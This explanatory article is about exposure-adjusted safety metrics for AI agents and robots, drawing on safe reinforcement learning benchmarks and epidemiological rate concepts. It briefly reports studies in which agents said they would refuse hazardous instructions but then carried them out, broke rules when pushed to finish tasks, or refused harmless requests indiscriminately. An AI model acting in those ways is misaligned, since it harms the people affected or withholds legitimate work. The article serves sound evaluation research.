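# Exposure-adjusted safety metrics: telling safe agents from agents that never meet a hazard

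## Why a low violation count can reward failure

Exposure-adjusted safety metrics measure how safely an artificial agent behaves, adjusting for how often it had the chance to behave unsafely. The simpler practice of counting an agent's safety violations and treating a lower count as better mixes how the agent behaves with how often it meets situations where that behavior matters. An agent too weak to get into those situations will therefore tend to score well. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare illness in groups that had different contact with its cause, as do road-safety researchers when they compare drivers who cover different distances.

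In this field, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. It can be a robot, a character in a simulation or a language model that works through software tools. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the language-model kind as a foundation model joined to a loop in which it observes, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and checks the outcome. An agent's policy is the rule that determines how it acts based on what it has observed. A policy can involve chance. For robots that take instructions in ordinary language, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy as a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction and everything the robot has observed so far. An episode is one run of the agent, from a starting state until it finishes, gives up or runs out of time.

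A safety requirement is a stated condition on an agent's behaviour, such as staying out of a restricted zone or not paying an unsigned invoice. A violation is a breach of a requirement. A hazardous situation is a state in which the agent's next actions could produce a violation. An opportunity is one countable occasion when a particular requirement applies and the agent can keep or break it. Exposure is the broader term for the agent's contact with possible failure, measured in hours, metres, tasks or opportunities.

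Common safety formulas don't count how often an agent had the opportunity to act unsafely. Li and colleagues define the safety violation rate as the share of all episodes that contain at least one unsafe action. Xu averages violations over the tasks in a benchmark. Constrained reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error while keeping some unwanted quantity under a limit, uses similar totals. An episode in which the agent never came near a hazard therefore improves the score as much as one in which it met a hazard and behaved well.

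### Two robots and a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building, and one doorway on its route opens onto a corridor where people walk. The safety requirement is to stop and look before going through. Engineers run two robots for 100 episodes each, and neither visits the doorway more than once per episode.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Visits to the doorway (opportunities) | 10 | 90 |
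| Violations | 5 | 9 |
| Tasks finished | 5 | 80 |
| Violations per episode | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Opportunities per episode | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Per-opportunity violation rate | 50% | 10% |

A broke the requirement on half of its visits to the doorway and B on one in ten, yet A looks safer by violation count because it had 5 violations to B's 9. A also finished only 5 deliveries to B's 80, which probably explains why it was so rarely at the doorway.

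A short identity connects the two comparisons:

violations per episode = opportunities per episode × violations per opportunity

For A this is 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, and for B it is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. The number of opportunities cancels, so the identity holds for any agent that met at least one opportunity. It is only arithmetic and implies nothing about causes. For an agent that met none, violations per episode is zero, the best possible score, and the per-opportunity rate is undefined.

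The building's owner, who asks how much harm the robots have caused so far, should look at violations per episode, and by that measure A did cause less. Someone deciding whether to trust a robot at the doorway, or whether to move it to a busier route, needs the per-opportunity rate, which measures how often the robot commits a violation when it has the opportunity. Opportunities per episode measures only how often those opportunities arise, and a robot may be absent from the doorway because its planner is cautious or because it is stuck behind a chair.

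The reversal also occurs in real data. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real phone use, such as a payment page or a permission request, and asked eight phone-operating models for the next action. They sorted each answer as safe, unsafe or neither, where "neither" covers taps in the wrong place, malformed commands and other irrelevant actions. On the 684 moments with references that they could score automatically, AutoGLM 9B took the unsafe action 9.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.4%. But AutoGLM took a relevant action, safe or unsafe, in only 28.5% of the moments, against 72.4% for Gemini. Among relevant actions, about 33% of AutoGLM's were unsafe and about 14% of Gemini's. The calculation is the same as in the doorway example, but here every model faced the same moments, so the 28.5% measures how often AutoGLM engaged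 with the hazard, not how often it reached one. On a subset of 102 screens where both the safe and the unsafe choice required a click on a particular target, AutoGLM took no relevant actions, so it had no unsafe actions and its unsafe rate among relevant actions is undefined.

### Four reasons for a low count

A robot may have few violations because it handles the doorway well, because it deliberately takes another route, because it declines the delivery, or because it isn't capable of committing the violation. The number of violations per episode can be the same in all four cases.

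Most people who call an agent safe mean that it shows skilled handling, as B did in its 81 clean visits. *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test built from ordinary requests with hidden risks, labels the corresponding outcome "safe completion", which means the agent achieves the user's goal and takes no unsafe action.

Deliberate avoidance is harder to judge from the outside, and it can itself be a form of safety. *R-HTN* (2026) compares planning agents in a simulated area with forbidden red zones and a maximum of five goals per episode. Adaptive agents navigated around the zones, while nonadaptive agents abandoned a goal if pursuing it would break a rule. Neither kind committed any state violations, whereas agents that simply carried out their orders committed four to six per episode. The adaptive and nonadaptive agents therefore had the same violation count, but the adaptive agents reached more goals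 than either of the other kinds, and the nonadaptive agents averaged between 2 and 2.5.

Abandoning a goal is close to refusing the request, which protects people if the request is dangerous but otherwise wastes their time. *BARC-Bench* lets an agent pass a task either by completing it safely or by stopping to ask the user, so a pass alone does not show which happened. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Mini had a false-positive rate of 35% in the study's idealized setting, meaning that it often treated harmless requests as dangerous. The study suggests that small models may achieve safety by refusing indiscriminately. Li and colleagues note that a model that refuses every task scores as safe but is useless, which is why researchers report task success alongside violations.

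*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model scoring well through inability. The paper counted how often models forged a certificate for a design. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, forged none, although larger models got past the same check. Its score was perfect because it never issued a verdict of any kind. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the same effect is possible in AgentHarm, a widely used benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks. AgentHarm scores agents by how much of the harmful task they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models compared on this measure, at 0.89 out of 1, ahead of the far more knowledgeable o3-mini at 0.77. But weak models do not always score well. Mistral-Nemo did worst of the 18 on a test of graduate-level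 science questions and scored only 0.35 for safety. Because the score counts refusals and failures alike, we cannot tell from it how much of Llama's 0.89 is due to incompetence.

These reasons affect different terms of the identity. Avoidance lowers opportunities per episode, and skilled handling lowers the violation rate per opportunity. Refusal lowers the first if the robot declines at the depot and the second if it stops at the doorway. Inability can also lower either, so dividing by opportunities only partly corrects for it. A robot that cannot find the doorway has few opportunities, and the division accounts for that. But a robot that reaches the doorway, tries to barge through and jams against the frame has had an opportunity without committing a violation, so its clumsiness lowers its violation rate.

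Failed execution seems to have kept the violation count low in trials on a real robot arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes how Grover had the language model GPT-6 Astra control the arm directly and gave it 15 hazardous instructions. The model had declined all 15 when Grover asked beforehand whether it would follow them, but in the trials it refused none and completed the harm in 4. Since it refused none, the other 11 most likely failed in execution. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) measured intention and completion separately on 90 desktop tasks with a concealed danger, ambiguity or contradiction. Llama-3.2-11B showed an intention to press ahead in 88.8% of tasks and managed to carry it out in 17.7%. For Claude Opus 4 the figures were 63.3% and 38.9%. Counting only completed harm would make the Llama model look less than half as dangerous as Claude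 Opus 4, although it was more willing to proceed.

In ordinary work, a low violation rate often has several causes at once. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 models on 41 office tasks in a simulated company. Amazon's Nova Pro committed a violation in 23% of its answered runs, similar to the best models in the study. But it did the task correctly in only 30 of 122 runs, the fewest of any model, while GPT-6 Astra, with a violation rate of 22%, did so in 88 of 123. Another 64 of Nova Pro's runs contained neither a violation nor a correct result, because the model either declined the work or got it wrong. Several tasks had a "safe twin", a look-alike in which the requested action is proper, and the 19 models together refused a twin only seven times. This makes blanket refusal an unlikely explanation for Nova Pro's low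 rate, though only some tasks had twins.

### What happens when the agent improves

Inability deserves separate treatment because the protection it gives does not last. Tang and colleagues call it brittle because it may vanish as soon as the model gets better at reading the screen and carrying out actions. Developers who rely on it sometimes acknowledge this. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a sample safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for a coding agent at a robotics company. One of its three supports is the claim that the model lacks the ability to scheme, a claim expected to be dropped from any future version. The other two, oversight of the code and physical controls on the robot, do not depend on the model being weak.

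Suppose engineers repair A's navigation so that it reaches the doorway in 90 of 100 episodes, as B does. If A still breaks the requirement on half of its visits, its violation count rises from 5 to 45. The count would stay at 5 only if A's per-opportunity rate fell to about 5.6%, well below B's. Similarly, if AutoGLM took relevant actions as often as Gemini and was unsafe in the same fraction of those cases as before, its overall unsafe share would rise from 9.5% to about 24%.

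Both forecasts assume that the per-opportunity rate stays constant while exposure grows. That is an empirical assumption, and the evidence on it is divided.

Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots from 200 of their cases, so the models had to act without seeing the phone. The average share of answers with no relevant action rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%. Dividing these averages puts the unsafe share of relevant actions at about 20% with screenshots and 18% without. With screenshots, the models therefore took roughly three times as many unsafe actions, even though their relevant actions were unsafe at nearly the same rate. The averages may hide differences between models, and restoring screenshots is a smaller change than training a more capable system.

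Comparisons between models are less reassuring for the forecaster. Across the eight phone agents, general ability correlated strongly with taking any relevant action (r = 0.906) but only weakly with choosing safely once they did (r = 0.239). We can therefore expect a more capable agent to meet more hazards, or at least to engage with more of them, but we can't predict how it will handle them. *LiveClawBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small set of 12 safety cases. Capable agents gathered more information and altered more files to reach the goal, which created new chances to leak or damage something, and the most capable model was not the safest. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which tests agents when a performance target conflicts with a constraint, compares smaller and larger models of the same family. In 12.5%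 of cases, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model behaved safely and the 120-billion-parameter version did not. In the Qwen3.6 family, the larger model was safe in 16.2% of cases where the smaller one failed, and the reverse happened in only 1.2%.

The rate can change even when the model stays the same. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 office scenarios in which an agent cannot fully reach its goal without breaking a rule, so every task contains an opportunity for a violation. With the rule in an internal document, 12 open models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. When they were instructed to see the task through, and sent back to work up to six times if they stopped early, they broke it in 43.6%. Most of the increase looks like a change in conduct rather than the result of extra opportunities, because giving the agents the extra turns without the instruction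 to continue did not significantly change violations in 23 of 24 comparisons. For gpt-oss-20b, inability probably played a part too. Without the push to continue, it used no work tool in 19.1% of the document-rule runs, and with the push its violations rose from 59.8% to 82.0%.

The rate also depends on the mix of hazards. MobileAgent 3.5, another of the phone agents, chose safely in 31.4% of its relevant actions over all 684 moments, and in 80.0% on the 102 screens where both choices were clicks. The full set includes many harmful instructions, which the agent was very bad at refusing, and the click-only subset leaves those out. A's 50% comes from ten visits to one doorway, so a forecast of 45 violations is reasonable only for a robot that will keep encountering similar doorways under similar instructions.

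## How safe reinforcement learning benchmarks score violations

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each step and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is above zero whenever the agent does something unsafe. Many of its benchmarks use simulated robots that have to work around hazards. Cost totals have been reported in these benchmarks since at least 2019, and designers have tried several ways to keep a useless agent from scoring well.

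### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function and a limit, d, on the total cost. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, set the agent this problem:

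maximize E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over runs, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The first sum is the expected return and the second is the expected cumulative cost. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, and a policy must satisfy all of them.

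Tomilin and colleagues evaluate a trained policy by averaging its undiscounted totals over 128 episodes. They call the policy safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, which is also the usual limit in Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this type. How strict this limit is depends on the length of the episode. In CRAX, an episode lasts 200 steps when a robot arm reaches for a target and 2,000 when a robot pushes a block. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, a limit of 25 allows a violation on one step in eight in the first task and one step in 80 in the second.

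Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to any positive limit when a violation would be catastrophic, such as a robot striking a person. They require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero, which is the same as setting the limit d to zero because costs are never negative. In their view, a positive limit confuses the problem statement with a setting that engineers tune until training works.

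Like a plain violation count, neither version records how often the agent could have incurred a cost.

### Standing still

A robot that never moves will satisfy the constraint in many tasks, whatever the limit. Its return is poor, but the constraint applies only to cost.

Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on Safety-Gymnasium and watched videos of the trained agents. Policies from two established methods, CPO and C-TRPO, stayed out of the part of the arena that held the goals and hazards. In a swimming task, they sometimes went backward or stayed in place. On Point Goal, where a small robot has to reach a target among hazards, CPO averaged a return of −1.5 and a safety cost of 9.3, and C-TRPO averaged a return of −2.5 and a cost of 8.7. Returns can be negative because the robot loses reward when it moves away from the target. A robot switched off at the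 start would presumably have scored zero for both return and cost, which is better than either trained policy.

The paper's two-state example shows how training can produce this behavior. From the first state, the agent can enter the second, which gives a reward and offers a choice between a risky action and a safe one. The best policy always enters and always takes the safe action. CPO selects the best nearby policy that meets the constraint, but if there is none, it reduces cost as fast as it can, regardless of reward. As long as the agent has some chance of taking the risky action, entering more often raises expected cost, so a CPO update never raises the probability of entering. An agent that begins by entering 10% of the time can therefore never earn more than 10% of the available reward, and it learns to avoid the hazard instead of learning to handle it. SB-TRPO requires only a fraction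 of the largest possible cost reduction at each update (75% in the main experiments), which allows it to correct the risky action itself.

Some tasks make it unsafe to stay still. GUARD, for example, includes "ghosts", hazards that move slowly toward the robot. When Zhao and colleagues replaced eight fixed hazards with eight ghosts, a learner with no safety training had higher costs with every type of robot. In the task with a simple point robot, the difference in cost between two of the safe-learning methods also grew. But ghosts change the task, and most benchmarks have relied on scoring rules instead.

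### Safety Gym's three measures

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei released Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium, at OpenAI in 2019. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) explains that Safety Gym and the benchmarks that followed it use the average return per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps the agent took. It is used because two methods can learn equally safe policies but incur very different total costs during training.

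The cost rate adjusts for exposure measured in time, so a robot trained for twice as many steps does not look worse merely because it ran longer. But time is a poor measure of the opportunity to commit violations when some agents spend more of it near hazards than others. If every episode has the same length, the cost rate is the episode cost divided by a constant, so it ranks agents in the same order as episode cost.

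If episode lengths differ, dividing by time can make the comparison more misleading. In the doorway example, delivery robot A committed 5 violations in 100 episodes and robot B committed 9. Suppose that A usually gets stuck and runs until a time limit of 400 steps, while B finishes in 200. A then has 5 violations in 40,000 steps and B has 9 in 20,000. B looks 1.8 times as dangerous as A by the plain count and 3.6 times as dangerous by the cost rate, although A breaks the rule on half of its visits and B on a tenth.

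Newer measures of safety in training share this weakness. Tomilin and colleagues gave four safe-learning methods a cumulative violation score, which is the average amount by which a method exceeds the cost limit during training, as a fraction of the limit. In a task where a humanoid has to walk forward below a speed limit, three of the four exceeded the cost limit at some point in training. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within it because it barely learned to walk. Its final return was 228, while the others reached between 1,626 and 2,443.

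Zhao and colleagues divide each method's return, cost and cost rate by those of an unconstrained learner on the same task. This makes results from easy and hard arenas comparable, but it does not correct for differences between agents in the same arena, so a motionless robot still has a cost of zero.

Ending an episode early also lowers its cost. In CRAX, an episode ends when a robot that can fall over, such as the humanoid, falls. A robot that falls on step 20 of 1,000 cannot violate any constraints in the remaining 980 steps. One task, in which a two-legged robot walks past hazard zones, adds a cost for the fall itself, which reduces the benefit of falling early.

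Other researchers stop the episode at the first violation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* because a robot may be unable to continue after a real accident. Each episode can then have at most one violation, which shrinks the measured differences between agents. Suppose one robot has a 50% chance of breaking a rule at each of ten doorways, and another has a 10% chance. Over complete routes, they average 5 violations and 1. If each run ends at the first violation, 99.9% of the first robot's runs contain a violation, compared with 65% of the second's, so the ratio between the two robots falls from 5 to about 1.5.

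### Return beside cost, and rankings of safe policies

The oldest remedy is to report return alongside cost, as Safety Gym did. Readers who check both can then spot a robot that avoids violations by not moving. However, this does not establish how much return should make up for a given cost, and discarding only the policies that another policy beats on both measures leaves some very bad ones. On Point Goal, C-TRPO would survive this filter because it had the highest safety probability of all 11 methods, with 88% of its episodes free of any violation, even though it moved away from the target on average.

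Tomilin and colleagues combine the columns by counting a method as winning a task if it has the highest return among the methods whose cost is below 25. They report wins beside the percentage of tasks in which each method was safe. The two numbers distinguish the methods well. PPOLag, which raises a penalty on cost whenever the agent exceeds the limit, was safe in every task at the two harder difficulty levels but won none. At each of those levels, P3O was safe in 75% of the eight tasks and won three.

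A win guarantees little when no safe policy does the task. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk forward while keeping four of its feet off the ground. Five methods counted as safe, with costs between 1.1 and 1.6, but their returns were between 0.0 and 0.1. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 136. One of P3O's three wins at that level comes from this task, with a return of 0.1. The safe robots probably fell over almost at once and ended the episode, though the paper doesn't give episode lengths to confirm this. They were not simply standing on all six feet, because that would have added cost at every step.

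A cost limit can also be too high to test whether an agent has learned to avoid violations. In the easiest version of a task where the humanoid has to move under a low ceiling, unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost during training, stayed within the limit with a cost of 20.2 and ranked first.

The cutoff also lets a cost difference smaller than the uncertainty in the results decide which method wins. On the easiest Point Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return of any method near the limit, 37.2, but counted as unsafe because its cost was 25.1. PPOLag won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues put the uncertainty of their results on this task at around 5%, far larger than the difference between those two costs.

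### Comparing agents at matched safety

Constrained methods tend to incur as much cost as their limit allows. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one training setting for PPOLag on the block-pushing task, its return rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost barely moved, from 24.6 to 24.9. When cost stays near the limit, return is the more informative measure.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately adjusted each method's internal safety threshold so that the methods would be about equally safe, then compared their returns. If the rewards lie beyond the hazards, an agent that earns more for the same number of violations has probably passed more hazards, with fewer violations per hazard.

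In the paper, the researchers attached two different recovery systems to the same trained policy for a four-legged robot. Each system overrides the policy when it predicts too much risk. The robot's violation rates were almost the same over 500 test episodes, at zero with the first system and 0.2% (one episode) with the second, but its average return was 0.75 with the first and 13.3 with the second. The first system overrode the policy on 98.7% of steps and the second on 78.0%, so the robot hardly attempted its task under the first.

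Matching violation rates is difficult, however. In the main comparison with the same robot, the three safety methods had violation rates from 1.3% to 22%, too far apart to compare their returns directly. A better design is to run each method at several settings and plot the curve. Wagner and colleagues did this for SB-TRPO by varying the share of the possible cost reduction that it requires. The points fell close to a straight line running from higher return to higher safety, and the rival methods mostly lay below it.

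Even perfect matching supports only a guess about the per-opportunity violation rate, and that guess fails if the higher-reward agent has found a route with fewer hazards.

### Scores that count only safe successes

Another approach is to give credit only when an agent succeeds and stays safe in the same episode. ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents that operate business websites, uses a metric called "completion under policy" that counts a finished task only if the agent broke none of the policies that applied to it. The motionless robot and the reckless one both score zero. In the doorway example, we do not know which deliveries involved a violation, but A has at most 5 safe successes in 100 episodes and B has at least 71.

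Wagner and colleagues use a version for tasks where success is a matter of degree. Their safe reward is

safe reward = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0]

where Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the return and cost of episode i, N is the number of episodes, and the bracket equals 1 if the episode had no cost and 0 otherwise. An unsafe episode therefore contributes zero however much it earned. CUP, another of the methods they tested, had a raw return of 7.2 on Point Goal, the highest of all, but only 15% of its episodes were free of violations and its safe reward was 0.95. SB-TRPO's raw return was 2.4 and its safe reward 1.6.

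When returns are negative, the formula can score an unsafe episode higher than a safe one. A robot that moves away from its target without touching anything may score −2, while one that drives through the hazards scores zero. C-TRPO's raw return on Point Goal was −2.5 and its safe reward was −2.2, so setting its unsafe episodes to zero improved its result. Wagner and colleagues partly guard against this by also reporting the safety probability, and by selecting the best safety probability only from methods with a positive safe reward.

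Joint scores also discard information about failures. Suppose two robots each complete 5 deliveries safely out of 100. One stays parked at the depot for the other 95 episodes, while the other runs into people in all of them. Both score 5%. The difference matters because failures are often unsafe. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated robot arms for excessive force, disturbed objects and similar faults. Across 18,000 episodes, 58% of failures contained a violation, compared with 22% of successes. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that weaker models failed more dangerously, contradicting the idea that weak robots are mostly harmless.

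Lyu and colleagues therefore report four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Fan and colleagues publish the success rate, the safety rate (the share of all episodes without a violation) and the success-but-unsafe rate. The rates of the same four outcomes follow by subtraction. The table gives them for four robot policies, two tested on tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and two on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365. The last column divides all unsafe episodes by all successes.

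| Policy | Tasks | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Unsafe episodes per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | Tabletop | 58.6% | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 0.33 |
| MolmoAct2 | Tabletop | 80.4% | 17.5% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.20 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Kitchen | 23.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 1.11 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Kitchen | 44.2% | 37.7% | 5.9% | 12.2% | 0.61 |

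Of the 18 tabletop policies, OpenVLA-7B has both the lowest success-but-unsafe rate and the lowest success rate (69.4%). Fan and colleagues attribute its low success-but-unsafe rate to its low success rate, because many of its unsafe episodes are failures, which the success-but-unsafe rate excludes. Across all episodes, successful or not, 22.6% of OpenVLA-7B's were unsafe, compared with 19.1% for MolmoAct2, which has the highest success rate.

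Dividing by successes does not remove the problem. OpenVLA-7B's successful episodes were unsafe 15.6% of the time, still less often than MolmoAct2's, at 17.9%. This may be because OpenVLA-7B succeeds mainly on the easier tasks, where there is less to knock over. If so, the two percentages cover different sets of tasks.

The two kitchen policies show how much these scores depend on competence. Both were unsafe in about half of all episodes and in about 46% of successful ones, but Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1. It therefore scored nearly twice as well on safe successes and nearly twice as badly on the success-but-unsafe rate.

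### Violations per completed task

A simpler measure, close to the last column of the table, divides all violations by the number of completed tasks. For the doorway robots, it gives 5/5 = 1.0 for A and 9/80 = 0.11 for B. An owner who needs 1,000 deliveries should expect about 1,000 violations from A and 113 from B, if conditions stay the same. Unlike the joint scores, this ratio includes the harm done in failed episodes. The benchmarks discussed above do not list it among their main measures, although most collect the data for it.

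It can be split in the same way as violations per episode:

violations per completed task = opportunities per completed task × violations per opportunity

For A this is 2.0 × 0.50 = 1.0, and for B it is 1.125 × 0.10 = 0.1125. B's rate per doorway visit is one fifth of A's, and B also makes fewer visits per delivery, so its overall score is almost nine times lower. A robot that reaches every customer by a back route with no doorway would score zero, so the measure rewards sensible avoidance.

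However, the ratio also penalizes an agent for incompetence unrelated to safety. Suppose a third robot behaves at the doorway exactly as B does, with 9 violations in 90 visits, but then drops half of its parcels on the stairs and completes only 40 deliveries. Its ratio is 0.23, twice B's. That figure is appropriate for someone paying per delivery, but it is the wrong measure of how the robot treats people at the doorway. A robot that completes no deliveries has no usable score, because its ratio is infinite if it committed a violation and undefined if it did not.

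In benchmarks with graded rewards, dividing cost by return gives a rough adjustment for exposure. In the easiest version of the CRAX task where a two-legged robot walks past hazard zones, FOCOPS had a cost of 6.2 and P3O a cost of 16.2, both well within the limit. Their returns were 877 and 9,137. FOCOPS therefore had the lower total cost, but P3O had the lower cost per 1,000 units of return, at about 1.8 compared with 7.1. The comparison is loose because the return includes a bonus for staying upright and the cost includes a penalty for falling.

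### How bad, and for how long

The counts of unsafe episodes above treat a light touch and a heavy blow alike, so Fan and colleagues add a severity index. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and a contact of 400 newtons or more scores 1. Each unsafe episode receives the score of its worst violation, and safe episodes receive zero. The average over all episodes therefore equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average severity. For OpenVLA-7B this is 0.226 × 0.77 = 0.174, and for MolmoAct2 it is 0.191 × 0.56 = 0.107. The policy with the fewest unsafe successes has the third-worst severity index of the 18 policies.

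Eckel and colleagues measure how long violations last instead. They describe two paths with similar total cost around a forbidden zone. On one, the agent spends 8 unsafe steps in a row, and on the other, never more than 3. Their measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch, and averages these values over batches during training. They regard long runs as more harmful. They also consider them less useful for learning, because an agent that skirts the edge of the zone finds out where the edge is.

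Duration is a poor guide to severity in some settings. On the tabletop tasks, Fan and colleagues found that when a robot exceeded a force limit, the longest stretch above the limit typically lasted one control step, while an object knocked out of place stayed there for more than 40 steps. Ranking violations by duration would therefore place a nudged salt shaker far above a hard collision in severity.

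Lyu and colleagues report risk exposure time, the number of steps an agent spends past a safety limit or within a set margin of it. It distinguishes a robot that passes close to a hot pan on the way to its goal from one that goes around it. Risk exposure time is a penalty, so a lower value is better. In an exposure-adjusted rate, exposure is instead the denominator, so more exposure lowers the rate for the same number of violations. The motionless robot gets a perfect risk exposure time of zero, but its violation rate would be undefined if that zero were the denominator.

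## How epidemiology defines who is at risk

A robot that never meets a hazard has no usable violation rate. Epidemiologists handle such cases with a general rule that people count in the denominator of a rate only while they could still have the event.

### Person-time

Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, distinguishes two measures of how common a disease is. The incidence proportion, or risk, is the number of people who develop the disease divided by the number followed for the whole period. The incidence rate has the same numerator but a different denominator, person-time, which is the sum of the time each person spent at risk:

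incidence rate = new cases ÷ total person-time at risk

In Rothman's illustration, researchers follow five people to see who dies of leukemia. One does, one dies in a car crash, one loses touch with the researchers, and two reach the end of the study. If they are followed for 4, 6, 2, 10 and 10 years respectively, the rate is one leukemia death in 32 person-years, or about 31 per 1,000 person-years. Dividing by the number of people instead gives one in five, or 20%, but this treats the person who lost touch after 2 years as if they had survived all 10.

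A proportion lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted only if the reader knows the period it covers, while a rate has no upper limit and its value depends on the unit of time. In another of Rothman's examples, 47 cases in 158 person-months come to 0.30 per person-month, or 3.57 per person-year. The second figure does not mean that 357% of the group fell ill. If the rate stays constant, its reciprocal, 0.28 years, is the average wait until the first event.

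Someone who recovers from a cold can catch another, so their time keeps counting toward the denominator. If an event can happen only once, or if researchers count only the first, the person's time stops counting when it happens. Likewise, an agent's steps after a violation belong in the denominator only if later violations would also count.

Rothman notes that an incidence rate treats all units of time at risk as equivalent. This is a poor approximation for an agent whose danger is concentrated in a few steps, unless "at risk" is defined narrowly.

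### The risk set

The risk set is everyone who could still have the event at a given moment. A woman who has had her uterus removed cannot develop uterine cancer, so she is not in the risk set for it. If 16 cases occur in a year among 10,000 women and 2,000 of them have had the operation, the rate is about 2.0 per 1,000 women at risk. Dividing by all 10,000 women would give 1.6 per 1,000.

A delivery robot two floors away from the doorway cannot break the stop-and-look rule on its next step. Counting every step made robot B look 3.6 times as dangerous as robot A. If each doorway visit lasts five steps and only those steps count, A has 5 violations in 50 steps at risk and B has 9 in 450. A's rate is then five times B's, the same ratio as for violations per visit. An office agent has to open a confidential file before it can leak the contents, so a run in which it never finds the file belongs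 in the denominator for task success but not for leaks.

In most medical studies, "at risk" means only that the event is possible. A hermit and a nursery teacher who both lack immunity to measles are both in the risk set, even though the teacher is much more likely to be exposed. Ordinary person-time therefore does not correct for large differences in contact.

Some medical measures have narrower denominators. Rothman describes the attack rate, the proportion of people who fall ill during an epidemic, and the secondary attack rate, the proportion who fall ill among susceptible people who had direct contact with someone from the first wave. Suppose two villages each have 1,000 susceptible people left after the first wave. In one, 20 have such contact and 10 of them fall ill. In the other, 400 have contact and 40 fall ill. If nobody catches the disease any other way, 1% of the susceptible people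 in the first village and 4% in the second fall ill in the second wave. But the secondary attack rates are 50% and 10%, so the ranking reverses, as it did with the two robots.

The case fatality rate is narrower still, since it covers only people who already have the disease. Rothman puts the rate for measles in the United States at about 1.5 deaths per 1,000 cases. Vaccination can make measles deaths rare without changing that figure.

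### Immortal time

Time in which the event could not happen biases a comparison most when it is all counted in one group. *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (Suissa, 2008) defines immortal time as a span of follow-up in which the outcome could not occur because of how the study defines exposure. "Exposure" here has its usual medical meaning of contact with a suspected cause or a treatment, such as taking a drug. Researchers first identified the problem in the 1970s, in studies of whether heart transplants prolonged life. Patients had to live long enough to receive a heart, so anyone who died waiting could only be counted as untreated.

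Suppose a drug has no effect. A hospital discharges 1,000 patients, and 10% of those still alive die in each three-month period. To keep the arithmetic simple, the deaths fall on the last day of the period. Nobody takes the drug in the first period, and 100 patients die. Half of the 900 survivors then start taking it. In the second period, 45 of the 450 users and 45 of the 450 nonusers die.

A researcher now classifies the 450 as users from the day they left the hospital. Their time as users then includes the three months before their first dose, when none of them could have died, because a patient who died in those months would never have become a user. The researcher therefore counts all 100 early deaths among the nonusers.

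| | Deaths | Three-month periods lived | Deaths per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, counted from discharge | 45 | 900 | 0.050 |
| Nonusers, counted from discharge | 145 | 1,000 | 0.145 |
| All time after starting the drug | 45 | 450 | 0.100 |
| All time without the drug | 145 | 1,450 | 0.100 |

In the first two rows, a useless drug appears to cut the death rate by about two-thirds. The difference disappears in the last two rows, where every patient counts as untreated until the first dose.

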